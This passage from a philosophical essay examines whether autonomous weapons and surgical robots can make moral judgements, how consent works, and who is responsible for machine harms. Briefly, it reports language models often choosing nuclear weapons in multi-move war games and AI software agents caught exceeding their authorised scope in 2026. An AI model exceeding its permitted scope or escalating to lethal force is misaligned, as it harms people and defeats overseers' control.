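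Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, concludes that autonomous weapons aren't full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. A language model is also a program, and it computes every answer through step-by-step arithmetic, but a program doesn't have to contain moral rules. McDowell claimed that any moral rules people drew up would sometimes give the wrong answer. He could be right even if a trained network gave the same answer as a wise person in every case, because the network's billions of numerical settings aren't rules about how to behave.

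Purves and colleagues suggest that moral judgement may require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views about particular cases until they fit together. They don't choose between these, because they believe that no computer could have any of them. They say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", which would make this an objection in principle. *Should we stop killer robots?* replies that predictions about what AI can never do have a poor record. Language models have strengthened that reply with respect to practical wisdom, since a model can now discuss the ditch in detail and change its answer when someone adds a new fact. But they have done little to settle whether a machine could be conscious, or whether moral judgement requires consciousness.

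If learning from examples can produce good judgement, the remaining question is how good that judgement is, and any objection based on the answer is contingent. One difficulty is that a model can be better at answering moral questions than at acting on the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, treats moral judgement and moral behaviour as separate subjects. The separation makes sense because somebody who asks a model about the ditch has already picked out the facts that matter. If the question mentions that the man is bleeding and has raised his arm, the model will easily identify surrender as relevant. A drone has to detect the arm itself, among everything else in view, while carrying out a mission that gives it a reason to shoot.

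The war games described earlier provide some evidence, from 2026, of this gap. GPT-5.2 seldom chose to use nuclear weapons in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark of single questions, but it often did in Payne's games, which required a series of moves. The comparison shows that good answers to single questions are weak evidence of how a model will behave over a series of decisions. But Payne's rules and scenarios also differed from the benchmark's in many other ways, and neither study tested morality, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would treat a wounded man.

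Models also have trouble with written moral questions. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which found that language models show some human biases in moral decisions more strongly than people do. Future models may well do better at both answering and acting.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which is supposed to work even if machines reach moral decisions as good as people's. It runs roughly as follows:

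1. It is morally objectionable to leave a decision to kill to something that can't act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action.
3. Machines don't have such attitudes.
4. Therefore it is objectionable to let a machine decide to kill, however good its decisions are.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who follows the law of war perfectly but cares nothing for the people it protects. The other is a racist who also follows the law but fights because he enjoys killing members of a group he hates. Most people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly recruited such men, even if none of them ever killed anyone unlawfully, and probably more uneasy if recruiting them was official policy. Purves and colleagues connect this reaction to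 a tradition going back to Augustine, which holds that fighting justly requires the right intention. They think a machine resembles the sociopath because moral reasons don't move it at all.

The examples may be persuasive partly because they raise other worries. People who object to recruiting a sociopath may suspect that he will break the rules when nobody is watching. The racist soldier's hatred is a bad reason for killing, whereas a machine has no reason at all. His example therefore doesn't show that an army of indifferent machines would be disturbing, though it might be.

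A more basic problem is that missiles and mines don't act for reasons either. If it were wrong to kill with something that has no reasons, nearly every modern weapon would be wrong. Purves and colleagues reply that an ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill, whereas an autonomous one would. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that their objection applies to a clever mine that can tell soldiers from children, but not to a crude one that kills both. They add that the clever mine could still be the better weapon overall, since sparing children also matters morally.

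Purves and colleagues' argument depends on a machine that chooses its victims but has no reasons for its choices, and these two conditions are hard to reconcile. If a drone really chooses to shoot a man in a ditch, it is hard to see why it couldn't have something like a reason, such as that he was reaching for his rifle. If it has no reasons, it seems more like a complicated mine, and the reasons that matter are those of the officer who launched it. Purves and colleagues could answer that the drone chooses only in the sense that its software determines which person dies. The officer had reasons for launching the drone but no reason for killing this man, because she didn't know he was there, so their complaint would be that nobody considered him.

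But an artillery crew may not know who is on the hill they are shelling, and few people think this means the crew's reasons don't count. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. Two of them also worked on the 2015 argument. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, disputes that argument.

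The argument is an objection in principle, since a more accurate machine would still have no reasons for what it does. But it doesn't support an absolute ban, because Purves and colleagues say that the objection always applies but can be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### Sampling and choosing

Language models can state reasons, which complicates the premise that machines have none. A drone with a language model could report that it held fire because a man seemed to be wounded. Keshet argues that such a statement wouldn't give the machine's own reason, and that a language model can't bear moral responsibility.

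Keshet starts from the premise that only an agent that commits itself to its actions can be responsible for them. A person who deliberately deceives a friend is committed to the deception and can answer for it, but a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed herself to anything. To make a commitment, he argues, an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition. Its reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. He thinks the outputs of language models get their meaning from people in the same way.

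He supports this by describing how the models produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program then usually samples, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two identical drones assessing the same man might therefore give different answers, one to hold fire and the other to shoot, simply because their random draws differed. Keshet is surely right that this isn't choosing, just as a soldier who rolled a die to decide whether to shoot wouldn't be exercising judgement.

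However, developers can switch the randomness off by making the program always take the most probable token. The two drones should then give the same answer, and Keshet would still deny that either had made a choice. So his argument must depend on the claim that nothing a model produces means anything to the model, rather than on sampling. For that claim he draws on older arguments by the philosopher John Searle, who held that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and by Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get their meaning if they are defined only by other symbols.

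Harnad's question is a stronger objection to a program that has only processed text than to an agent that acts in the world. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that observes the effects of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt. A drone would also have cameras, so its symbols would have some connection to the things around it. Keshet replies that models which process images still rely too heavily on text and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Engineers might correct those faults, and this part of his argument would then no longer hold. The view he takes from Searle would remain, because it applies to any program, however well it performs.

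Keshet also considers the objection that models can already produce sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model might say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. But people contradict themselves too, and a model can write a reconciliation if somebody points out the contradiction. Keshet would call this a simulation of reasoning, but then it is unclear what a model could do that would count as evidence against him. Improvements in machines would therefore not undermine his conclusion, but someone who doesn't already share his view of meaning has little reason to accept it.

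Even if he is right, it could still be permissible for a machine to decide to kill. He concludes that the people and institutions that build and use a model remain responsible for it, and an army could accept that and still use the drone. To rule the drone out, one would also have to show that only someone who can be held responsible for a killing may decide on it.

### Must the judge be human?

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war implicitly requires a human being to decide whether to use lethal force, and that nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process. Heyns reports that, on this argument, any killing a machine decides on is arbitrary, and international law forbids taking life arbitrarily. The killing would be unlawful even if the person killed was an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

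Asaro bases this on his view of legal judgement. General rules never settle every case, so someone has to ask whether a rule fits the case, listen to conflicting interpretations and be open to challenge. In a court, judges, lawyers and witnesses share this work. A soldier has to do it alone and quickly, but Asaro thinks the soldier has the same duty to consider what he is about to do. A program that sorted people into lawful and unlawful targets would skip this consideration, even if it sorted them correctly. Asaro therefore rejects any comparison of error rates. If a machine can tell civilians from fighters better than people can, he would have it advise soldiers and leave the decision to them.

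Some legal texts seem to assume human decision-makers. Heyns points to the Hague Convention's requirement that combatants have a person in command. But an officer who launches a drone may satisfy that requirement, since she commands the operation even if she doesn't choose the target.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), the lawyer Michael Schmitt replies to critics, including Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. He opens with Seneca's remark that a sword is only "a tool in the killer's hands", and argues that the existing law of war is enough, without a further rule about who or what makes the final decision. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a military target, and it prohibits commanders from using a lawful weapon where the attack would be indiscriminate or would do excessive harm to civilians. On his view, if a drone can't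 reliably recognise surrender, a commander must not send it where people are likely to surrender.

Asaro and Schmitt disagree about how specific a human decision has to be. Schmitt's commander applies the law to a type of weapon, a place and a period of time. Asaro wants someone to consider the particular lives at stake each time a weapon uses force. Artillery crews can meet Asaro's standard up to a point, because they decide on each bombardment shortly before it happens, even if they can't see everyone it will hit. The officer who launched the drone made her decision before the man had fallen into the ditch. Her decision is less troubling if the drone searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes than if it searches farmland for a day. This difference supports strict limits on where and how long such weapons may operate, but it doesn't show that every decision a machine makes is arbitrary.

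In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) takes almost the opposite view to Asaro's. He defends letting autonomous machines make, administer and enforce law, including, by implication, the law of war. He claims in his subtitle that the values behind the rule of law require this. One of those values is that similar cases should have similar outcomes, which frightened soldiers and tired judges don't always achieve. But current language models would be a poor choice for achieving consistency, since the ones that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answer when asked the same question again.

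Asaro's objection is one of principle, so he could grant that machines will become perfectly consistent and still hold it. He thinks human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice, so a process without it would be administration, however fair its results. The objection works only if one accepts this account of justice. Someone who thinks the law of war exists mainly to protect people could reasonably reply that the wounded man cares more about whether he is shot than about who interprets the law.

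### The dignity of the person killed

Heyns also asks whether it would be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, enemy fighters as much as civilians, even if they could obey the law of war and would save lives overall. He answers that a human being should make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines can't do this because they "lack morality and mortality". Other writers usually express this objection as a claim about dignity, and some campaigners speak of "death by algorithm". Heyns writes mostly about humanity and the value of life. He mentions the complaint that autonomous weapons treat people like vermin, and compares the weapons to a mechanised pesticide.

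Soldiers can also be merciful when the law doesn't require it. Suppose the man in the ditch is nineteen, alone and obviously terrified, but neither wounded nor surrendering. A soldier could lawfully shoot him but might decide not to. Heyns worries that armies will build machines to meet the minimum standard for human conduct, and that nobody will be left on the battlefield who could do better. A programmer could add a rule to capture people where possible, which might save this man's life, but that would still be different from mercy because no one would have looked at him and decided to let him live.

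Heyns calls this an overriding consideration. If letting machines decide to kill is wrong in itself, he writes, no level of technical competence can justify it. That is an objection in principle, but his recommendations are more cautious. He asks states to suspend at least the testing, production and use of these weapons until they agree on a framework. He also puts the burden on anyone who wants to use them to show that a specific use should be allowed, which nobody could do if the objection were overriding.

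The roboticist Amanda Sharkey examined arguments from dignity in 2019 and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on them alone. She accepted that the weapons can violate human dignity in several senses of the word, but so can other weapons and technologies. The word also has so many meanings that two people can agree that a weapon violates dignity while objecting to different things. People killed by a bomb dropped from several kilometres up receive no more consideration than people killed by an autonomous drone, so anyone who finds death by machine uniquely undignified needs to explain why it is worse than death by such a bomb.

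Sparrow tries to explain the objection to killing by robot in terms of respect. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons, so that an attack expresses an attitude to the individual and not just to the situation. Sparrow argues that unless robots become moral agents, it is more natural to regard them as tools, so the attitude that matters is the officer's. Even if a robot can't have this attitude, it doesn't follow that it kills without respect. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates seldom knows whom it will kill, and someone who lays a mine can't know. If respect is possible in those cases, it should be possible for an officer who launches a drone.

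Sparrow concludes that the disrespect lies in what people express by choosing to kill this way. What counts as respectful depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it shows. Societies differ over which treatment of a corpse shows contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill. He takes this as a sign that most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful, and he thinks their shared understanding helps make it so.

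Defenders of the weapons reply that the victim dies from the same missile whether a drone, a pilot or a remote operator fires it. Sparrow answers that the officer's means of killing is the whole robot, including its choice of target. If we treat her as the killer when asking whether she respected her victim, we must treat the robot as the means she used. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the means could be disrespectful. To show that it is, Sparrow still has to rely on what people think of it.

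People who say in surveys that robots shouldn't kill may think such killing is disrespectful, or may expect the robots to shoot the wrong people. If most public hostility comes from fear of mistakes, it could fade as the machines improve, which would weaken Sparrow's argument. He would need evidence that people would still object to a robot that made no mistakes. Such evidence might also carry some legal weight, because a long-standing provision called the Martens Clause refers to the "dictates of public conscience".

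Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them. If people do object for the reason he gives, better targeting wouldn't answer them, so his objection is one of principle. But it could lapse even if the machines stayed the same, because a generation that grew up with armed robots might see no more disrespect in them than most people now see in artillery.

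## Does surgery require moral judgement too?

A surgeon and her patient usually both want the patient to get better. But getting better can mean living longer or keeping the ability to speak, work or have sex, and an operation sometimes forces a choice between them. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise et al., 2025) calls an issue ethical if facts alone can't settle it and someone has to judge what is good or right. By that definition, surgeons deal with ethical issues during ordinary operations.

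### Choices during an operation

Gliomas are tumours that spread into working brain tissue. Removing more of a glioma tends to lengthen the patient's life, but it can also damage language or memory. Surgeons therefore often wake the patient and test these abilities as they operate. According to *Brain Plasticity Profiling as a Key Support to Therapeutic Decision-Making*, a surgeon may deliberately leave some of the tumour behind to protect language or memory. Other surgeons cut beyond the tumour into tissue that still works. *A novel high-resolution test battery for language mapping in awake craniotomy* (2026) credits this approach with near-normal life expectancy for patients with low-grade gliomas, but warns that it may put their quality of life at risk.

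Two surgeons could agree about all the risks and still disagree about how much fluency a patient should give up for another year of life. In *Level I and II deficits*, a survey on awake brain surgery, 96.1 per cent of respondents said that removing the whole tumour did not justify even minor cognitive deficits. They also rated the patient's job or career as the most important factor in deciding when to stop an awake operation, and no sensor in the operating theatre can detect how much a career matters to a patient.

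A surgeon working through small openings may also have to decide whether to switch to open surgery, which gives her better access but leaves a larger wound. Or she may find that a cancer has spread further than the scans suggested, and have to decide whether to stop. Removing the main tumour might gain the patient a few months, several weeks of which he would spend recovering. A machine might estimate these outcomes better than she can, but its estimates wouldn't show how much he would mind spending those weeks that way.

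A surgeon who finds something unexpected can sometimes let the patient decide what to do. The woman with a growth on her ovary consented only to an appendix operation, so the surgeon could finish that, let her wake up and ask her. She might then need a second operation, but she would decide for herself whether to risk her fertility. If the growth were bleeding heavily, there would be no time to ask. A robot could follow a rule to ask unless waiting was too dangerous, but someone would still have to decide how much danger justified going ahead without consent.

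### Sparing the nerves or removing the cancer

Prostate surgery shows how to separate the technical question from the patient's preference. A bundle of nerves and blood vessels runs along each side of the prostate. Sparing the bundles lowers the risk of incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but cancer cells may remain in them.

*Intraoperative Techniques Aiding Margin Assessment and Nerve Sparing During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2026) describes NeuroSAFE, a way to check during the operation. The surgeon removes the prostate while sparing both bundles, then inks the prostate's surface where it lay next to them. Pathologists freeze, slice and stain this tissue, then look for cancer at the inked edge. This takes about 35 minutes, while the surgeon continues with other parts of the operation. If even one cancerous cell touches the ink, the margin is positive, and the surgeon removes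 the bundle on that side.

*Intraoperative assessment and reporting of radical prostatectomy specimens to guide nerve‐sparing surgery* reports on 491 of these checks in 258 men. The margin was positive in 15.1 per cent of them. But when surgeons then removed the bundle, they found no tumour in it 72.2 per cent of the time. Errors in the quick check explain only part of this, because a slower examination later confirmed 85.1 per cent of the positive results.

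Whether cancer touches the ink is a technical question, and software might eventually answer it better than a pathologist. The probability that the bundle contains tumour, q, is also technical. It was about 28 per cent for these men. Let T be how bad it would be for a particular man to keep a bundle with tumour in it, and N how bad it would be for him to lose the bundle. Removing it costs him N whether or not there is tumour inside, so removal is the better choice only if

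q × T > N, which means T / N > 1 / q ≈ 3.6

Assuming that removing the bundle gets rid of all the remaining tumour, a man should lose the bundle only if he thinks keeping the tumour would be more than 3.6 times as bad as losing the nerves. One man might think it 20 times as bad. Another might think it only twice as bad, because he values his sex life highly and would accept further treatment later. These two men should have different operations even if their slides look the same under the microscope.

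Better evidence can change q. Nine men in the study had low-grade cancer that touched the ink for a millimetre or less on a single slide. None of them had tumour in the bundle, but by the zero-failure bound the probability for such men could still be as high as 28 per cent, the same as for the whole group. If a larger study lowered that figure to 5 per cent, removal would make sense only for men whose T was more than 20 times their N. No study can measure that ratio for a particular man, including the randomised trial of 381 men that *Contemporary Evidence for Optimization of Robotic Radical Prostatectomy Outcomes* (2026) cites as support for the check's functional benefit.

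A rule of always removing the bundle after a positive margin applies the same weighting to every patient. Whoever wrote the rule made the moral judgement, as with the limits in Arkin's ethical governor. But the surgeon can ask each man before the operation what he would want after a positive margin, and a robot could then act on his answer.

### What consent changes

A patient agrees to an operation, can refuse it and expects to benefit from it. The target of a weapon has no say in the attack, and any benefit goes to the other side. A fighter has not agreed to a 1 per cent chance that a drone will misread his raised arm. He can try to surrender, but that helps him only if the drone recognises the gesture.

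This difference weakens some objections to autonomous weapons when critics apply them to surgery. Purves and colleagues object that a machine has no reasons for killing. If a patient chooses a robot because it makes fewer mistakes, she has her own reasons for the operation, and it is hard to see why the robot needs any. Sparrow's objection that killing by robot expresses disrespect is also weak when the robot is doing what the patient asked.

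The contrast between surgery and weapons is less sharp in emergencies. An unconscious accident victim can't consent, so doctors have to act on what they think he would want. But he still stands to benefit, unlike the target of a weapon. Being able to refuse an autonomous surgeon also means less to a patient who has no human surgeon within reach.

Patients must understand what they are agreeing to for their consent to count. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an American society of surgeons, explains that a doctor must disclose what the procedure involves, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. When AI takes part, the paper recommends that the surgeon also explain what it does, how she can override it and how much experience she has with it. She should also be ready to discuss how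 the patient's care might differ without it.

### Can a patient agree to what nobody foresaw?

Patients already agree to some decisions that nobody can describe in advance. They let a surgeon deal with whatever she finds, within limits, because they know roughly how surgeons are trained and have had a chance to tell her what matters to them. To trust a robot the same way, a patient would need some idea of the sort of choices it makes.

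*Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* (2021) argues that consent can extend even to systems that teach themselves, provided the patient has agreed to their involvement and the doctor keeps direct control of the final decision. The argument depends mainly on the second condition, which lets the patient rely on the doctor for anything unforeseen. It therefore doesn't show that anyone could consent to a level 5 robot, which has no doctor in charge.

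Consent seems to cover an unforeseen choice if the patient understood what kind of choice he was handing over. A patient who lets a robot decide where to place his stitches has accepted that it may place them in an unusual pattern, but he hasn't agreed to let it remove a nerve bundle, even if it was trained to prefer a clean margin. He could give it further instructions beforehand, but as with written moral rules, there will eventually be a case they don't cover, and the robot will then need someone to ask.

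Systems that keep learning after a hospital starts using them make informed consent harder. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that such a system can change between a patient's visits, and that copies in different hospitals can come to behave differently as they learn from different patients. A patient who returns for a second operation may therefore face different risks than in the first. The system might even suddenly lose something it had learned. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that standard information about the treatment may not be enough for consent, and that the manufacturer may be unable to state the risks of the version in use.

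A hospital can avoid much of this problem by using a "locked" system, whose settings stay fixed after approval. If the system keeps learning instead, the patient should at least know that it changes, when it last changed and how many operations the current version has done. She may also want to know whether her operation will help train it. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that continuous learning mixes treatment with research, which matters to patients who fear becoming research subjects.

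The law requires some disclosure, though less than this. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, while Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The Italian rule fits surgery better, because a patient under anaesthetic probably does not interact with the robot.

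### What patients and surgeons think

Patients seem more willing to let a robot move the instruments than to let it make important decisions. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in 2025 with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of these, 56 per cent were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The figure was 43 per cent if the robot controlled the instruments (46 per cent in the article's abstract) and 14 per cent if it made decisions that could leave them disabled. All the patients expected the surgeon to be in the room.

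Ninety-eight per cent of them wanted to be told how the surgeon would use the robot, 88 per cent wanted to know the risk of unexpected complications, and 70 per cent wanted to know how many times the robot had done the operation. Several compared using a robot to letting a trainee take part, which they would also expect the surgeon to mention.

These patients may be more favourable to semi-autonomous surgery than most. Only 9.7 per cent of those invited took part, and the interviewers began by describing some of its benefits. The questions were also hypothetical.

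Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,221 American adults online in October 2020 for *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*. Respondents viewed fully autonomous robots less favourably than semi-autonomous or surgeon-controlled ones. The results aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' because of the survey's age and because its "semi-autonomous" robots gave guidance but did nothing without the surgeon.

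Shen and colleagues attribute people's attitudes largely to concerns about safety and reliability. If that is right, much of the public's objection should fade as robots improve. But the study measured these concerns poorly. Its safety questions scored 0.22 and its reliability questions 0.26 on a standard measure of whether answers to related questions agree, where anything below 0.5 counts as low. The patients in Wu and colleagues' study also valued a surgeon's empathy and their personal connection with her, which a more accurate robot wouldn't provide.

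Some people misunderstand what surgical robots do. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Boys and colleagues in which 21 per cent of 747 respondents believed that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously during surgery. In *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* (2025), 79.6 per cent of respondents believed that a surgical robot couldn't make autonomous decisions. Patients may also expect a robot to do better than a surgeon working without one. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026) reports that, of 116 spine patients surveyed, 65 per cent thought robot-assisted surgery was more accurate and 63 per cent thought it was less invasive. A surgeon therefore can't assume that a patient who agrees to "robotic surgery" understands what the robot does.

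There is less evidence about surgeons. Hashimoto and colleagues report that surgeons in interview studies generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship". In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (2026), a gynaecologist said that a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a doctor's approval. These interviews show what some surgeons think, but not how many agree. Surgeons may underestimate how much patients want to know. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which patients were more likely than surgeons to consider every type of information about robotic surgery essential.

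### Can the surgeon plan and the robot cut?

Some surgeons think no machine can take over their judgement. Gumbs and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Ozmen and Oviedo as insisting that judgement and responsibility remain irreducibly human. This could mean that machines judge badly, which could change, or that a human must decide on principle, however well machines judge.

*Mysteries, Epistemological Modesty, and Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) argues that continued reliance on the judgement of individual surgeons may cause preventable harm. But it recommends AI as an aid to surgeons' decisions, so it does not directly support handing those decisions over to AI.

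One compromise is for the surgeon to make the judgements and plan the operation, and for the robot to carry out the plan. Gumbs and colleagues give the example of radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises. People can decide in advance how close the beam may come to healthy tissue, and the patient can discuss the plan before agreeing to it. Laser eye surgery and bone milling divide the work in much the same way.

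Much new software doesn't follow this division. In *The digital scalpel*, O'Keeffe (2026) argues that AI is entering surgery as an extension of the surgeon's judgement rather than her hand. For instance, software may judge whether she has exposed the right structures before she cuts.

The division also breaks down in soft tissue, because cutting reveals things the plan didn't include. Khanna and colleagues list unexpected events, natural variations in anatomy and the effects of earlier operations. Suppose the plan is to spare a man's nerves, but they turn out to be stuck to the prostate. Cutting closer to the prostate may leave cancer behind, and cutting further out may damage the nerves. Every millimetre of the cut then involves a value judgement that can't be made as a separate step.

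A robot that had learned by imitation would probably cut where the surgeons in its recordings usually did. It would then apply their usual balance between removing cancer and sparing nerves to this man, although nobody had chosen that balance for him. Engineers could improve on this by letting the surgeon set the balance himself before the operation, so that the robot cut closer for one man than for another. That would work for choices the engineers had foreseen, such as this one.

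Khanna and colleagues doubt that AI could handle the rest, because surgeons rely on practical knowledge that they can't put into words. But they also say surgeons gain it through practice and exposure to many different situations, and a policy can learn from examples too. So a robot might eventually recognise a stuck bundle and free it as skilfully as a surgeon. Both would still need to find out beforehand what the man wanted, because if an artery beside the bundle starts to bleed, neither can wake him up to ask.

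## Who is responsible when an autonomous machine kills or injures?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because a machine made the decision. A surgeon who carelessly cuts an artery is clearly to blame, but if a robot cuts it, the surgeon may have followed the manual exactly and the engineers may have been unable to foresee the cut.

### When the manual no longer describes the machine

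*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act on them. An operating manual passes control from manufacturer to operator by specifying what the machine will do in normal use. Candles come with an unwritten manual, so we blame the person who lit the candle if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer if it explodes.

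This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, and no one in the building chose it. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines and must therefore find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

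Matthias's argument is weaker for a locked system, which no longer learns. People can test such a system and expect the results to hold under the same conditions, which gives them back some of the control he says they lose.

Some accidents have no culprit even when no learning machine is involved. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines a responsibility gap in a way that excludes such accidents. A gap exists if something that can make decisions but can't be morally responsible does a harmful act, nobody is responsible for the act, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. Himmelreich admits that the definition also seems to cover animals, and he hesitates to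 say that gaps are bad in themselves.

### Three suspects for a war crime

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It knows the soldiers are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

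He first considers the programmers. They would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. An autonomous machine can also, by its nature, make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

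The next person who might be responsible is the commander who sent the aircraft. Her orders influence but don't determine what it does. Sparrow concludes that if the machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to hold her responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow argues that we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could cut the machine's electricity or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the machine on learning that it was innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument, but few replies to Sparrow depend on holding the robot responsible.

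If all three are innocent, nobody can be held responsible for the killings. Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Besides appealing to respect, he argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed the soldiers and why, and that courts can't prosecute war crimes unless somebody is responsible for them. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that, by their nature, typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

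### The premise about the commander

Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the claim that the commander isn't responsible. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because she took that risk when she fired. He also accepts that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon if its autonomy meant only that nobody could fully predict what it would do. His argument therefore works only if the machine is autonomous in a stronger sense than being unpredictable, but still can't be held responsible itself.

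He compares this machine to a child soldier, who makes decisions without understanding them well enough to be responsible for them. But he concedes that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". This is a serious weakness in his argument, because only that sense of "could" separates the machine from artillery. By his own account, the weapons of 2007 still belonged with artillery. The software agents that AI laboratories caught exceeding their authorised scope in 2026 may be closer to the machine he had in mind.

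The comparison with child soldiers can also count against him. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them. Nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to do it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone. Simpson and Müller do think real gaps exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain. Unlike Kony's child soldiers, they had not been armed or sent out to fight by anyone, and if their parents couldn't have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible.

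This reply is good when the machine is known to be incompetent. But if trials have shown that it recognises surrender better than soldiers do, sending it isn't negligent. If it still bombs the column, the comparison with Kony doesn't help establish who is responsible.

### Failures within the permitted rate

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths caused by an autonomous weapon would be nobody's fault, but argue that this doesn't necessarily make it wrong to use the weapon. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, no one is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Similarly, a regulator might accept that a malaria drug causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. The company that sells it may owe those patients compensation, but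 it isn't to blame. By the same reasoning, it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants.

They require that the weapon put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. A lower death toll is not enough, because how the risk is shared also matters. The figures below follow their example of a population of 20 million people.

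| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before. The fourth is also unequal, yet everyone is safer than if nothing had been done. Simpson and Müller think a good enough autonomous weapon would be like the fourth policy, because the army using it would no longer risk its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side would be safer too.

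The comparison assumes that the war is happening anyway. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more often, and civilians could then be in more danger overall even if each attack were safer. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious but do not resolve it. Checking that a weapon meets the standard is also hard. By the zero-failure bound, an army would need to carry out about 300 attacks on combatants without hitting a civilian to show that fewer than one in 100 such attacks would hit one.

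Under Simpson and Müller's account, an investigator may also be unable to tell a dead civilian's family whether somebody failed or whether the death was one the standard permits, because a single death can't show whether the weapon is worse than the standard allows. They do hold public authorities responsible for setting the standard and testing weapons against it, and blameworthy if they don't.

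### Answering for a risk

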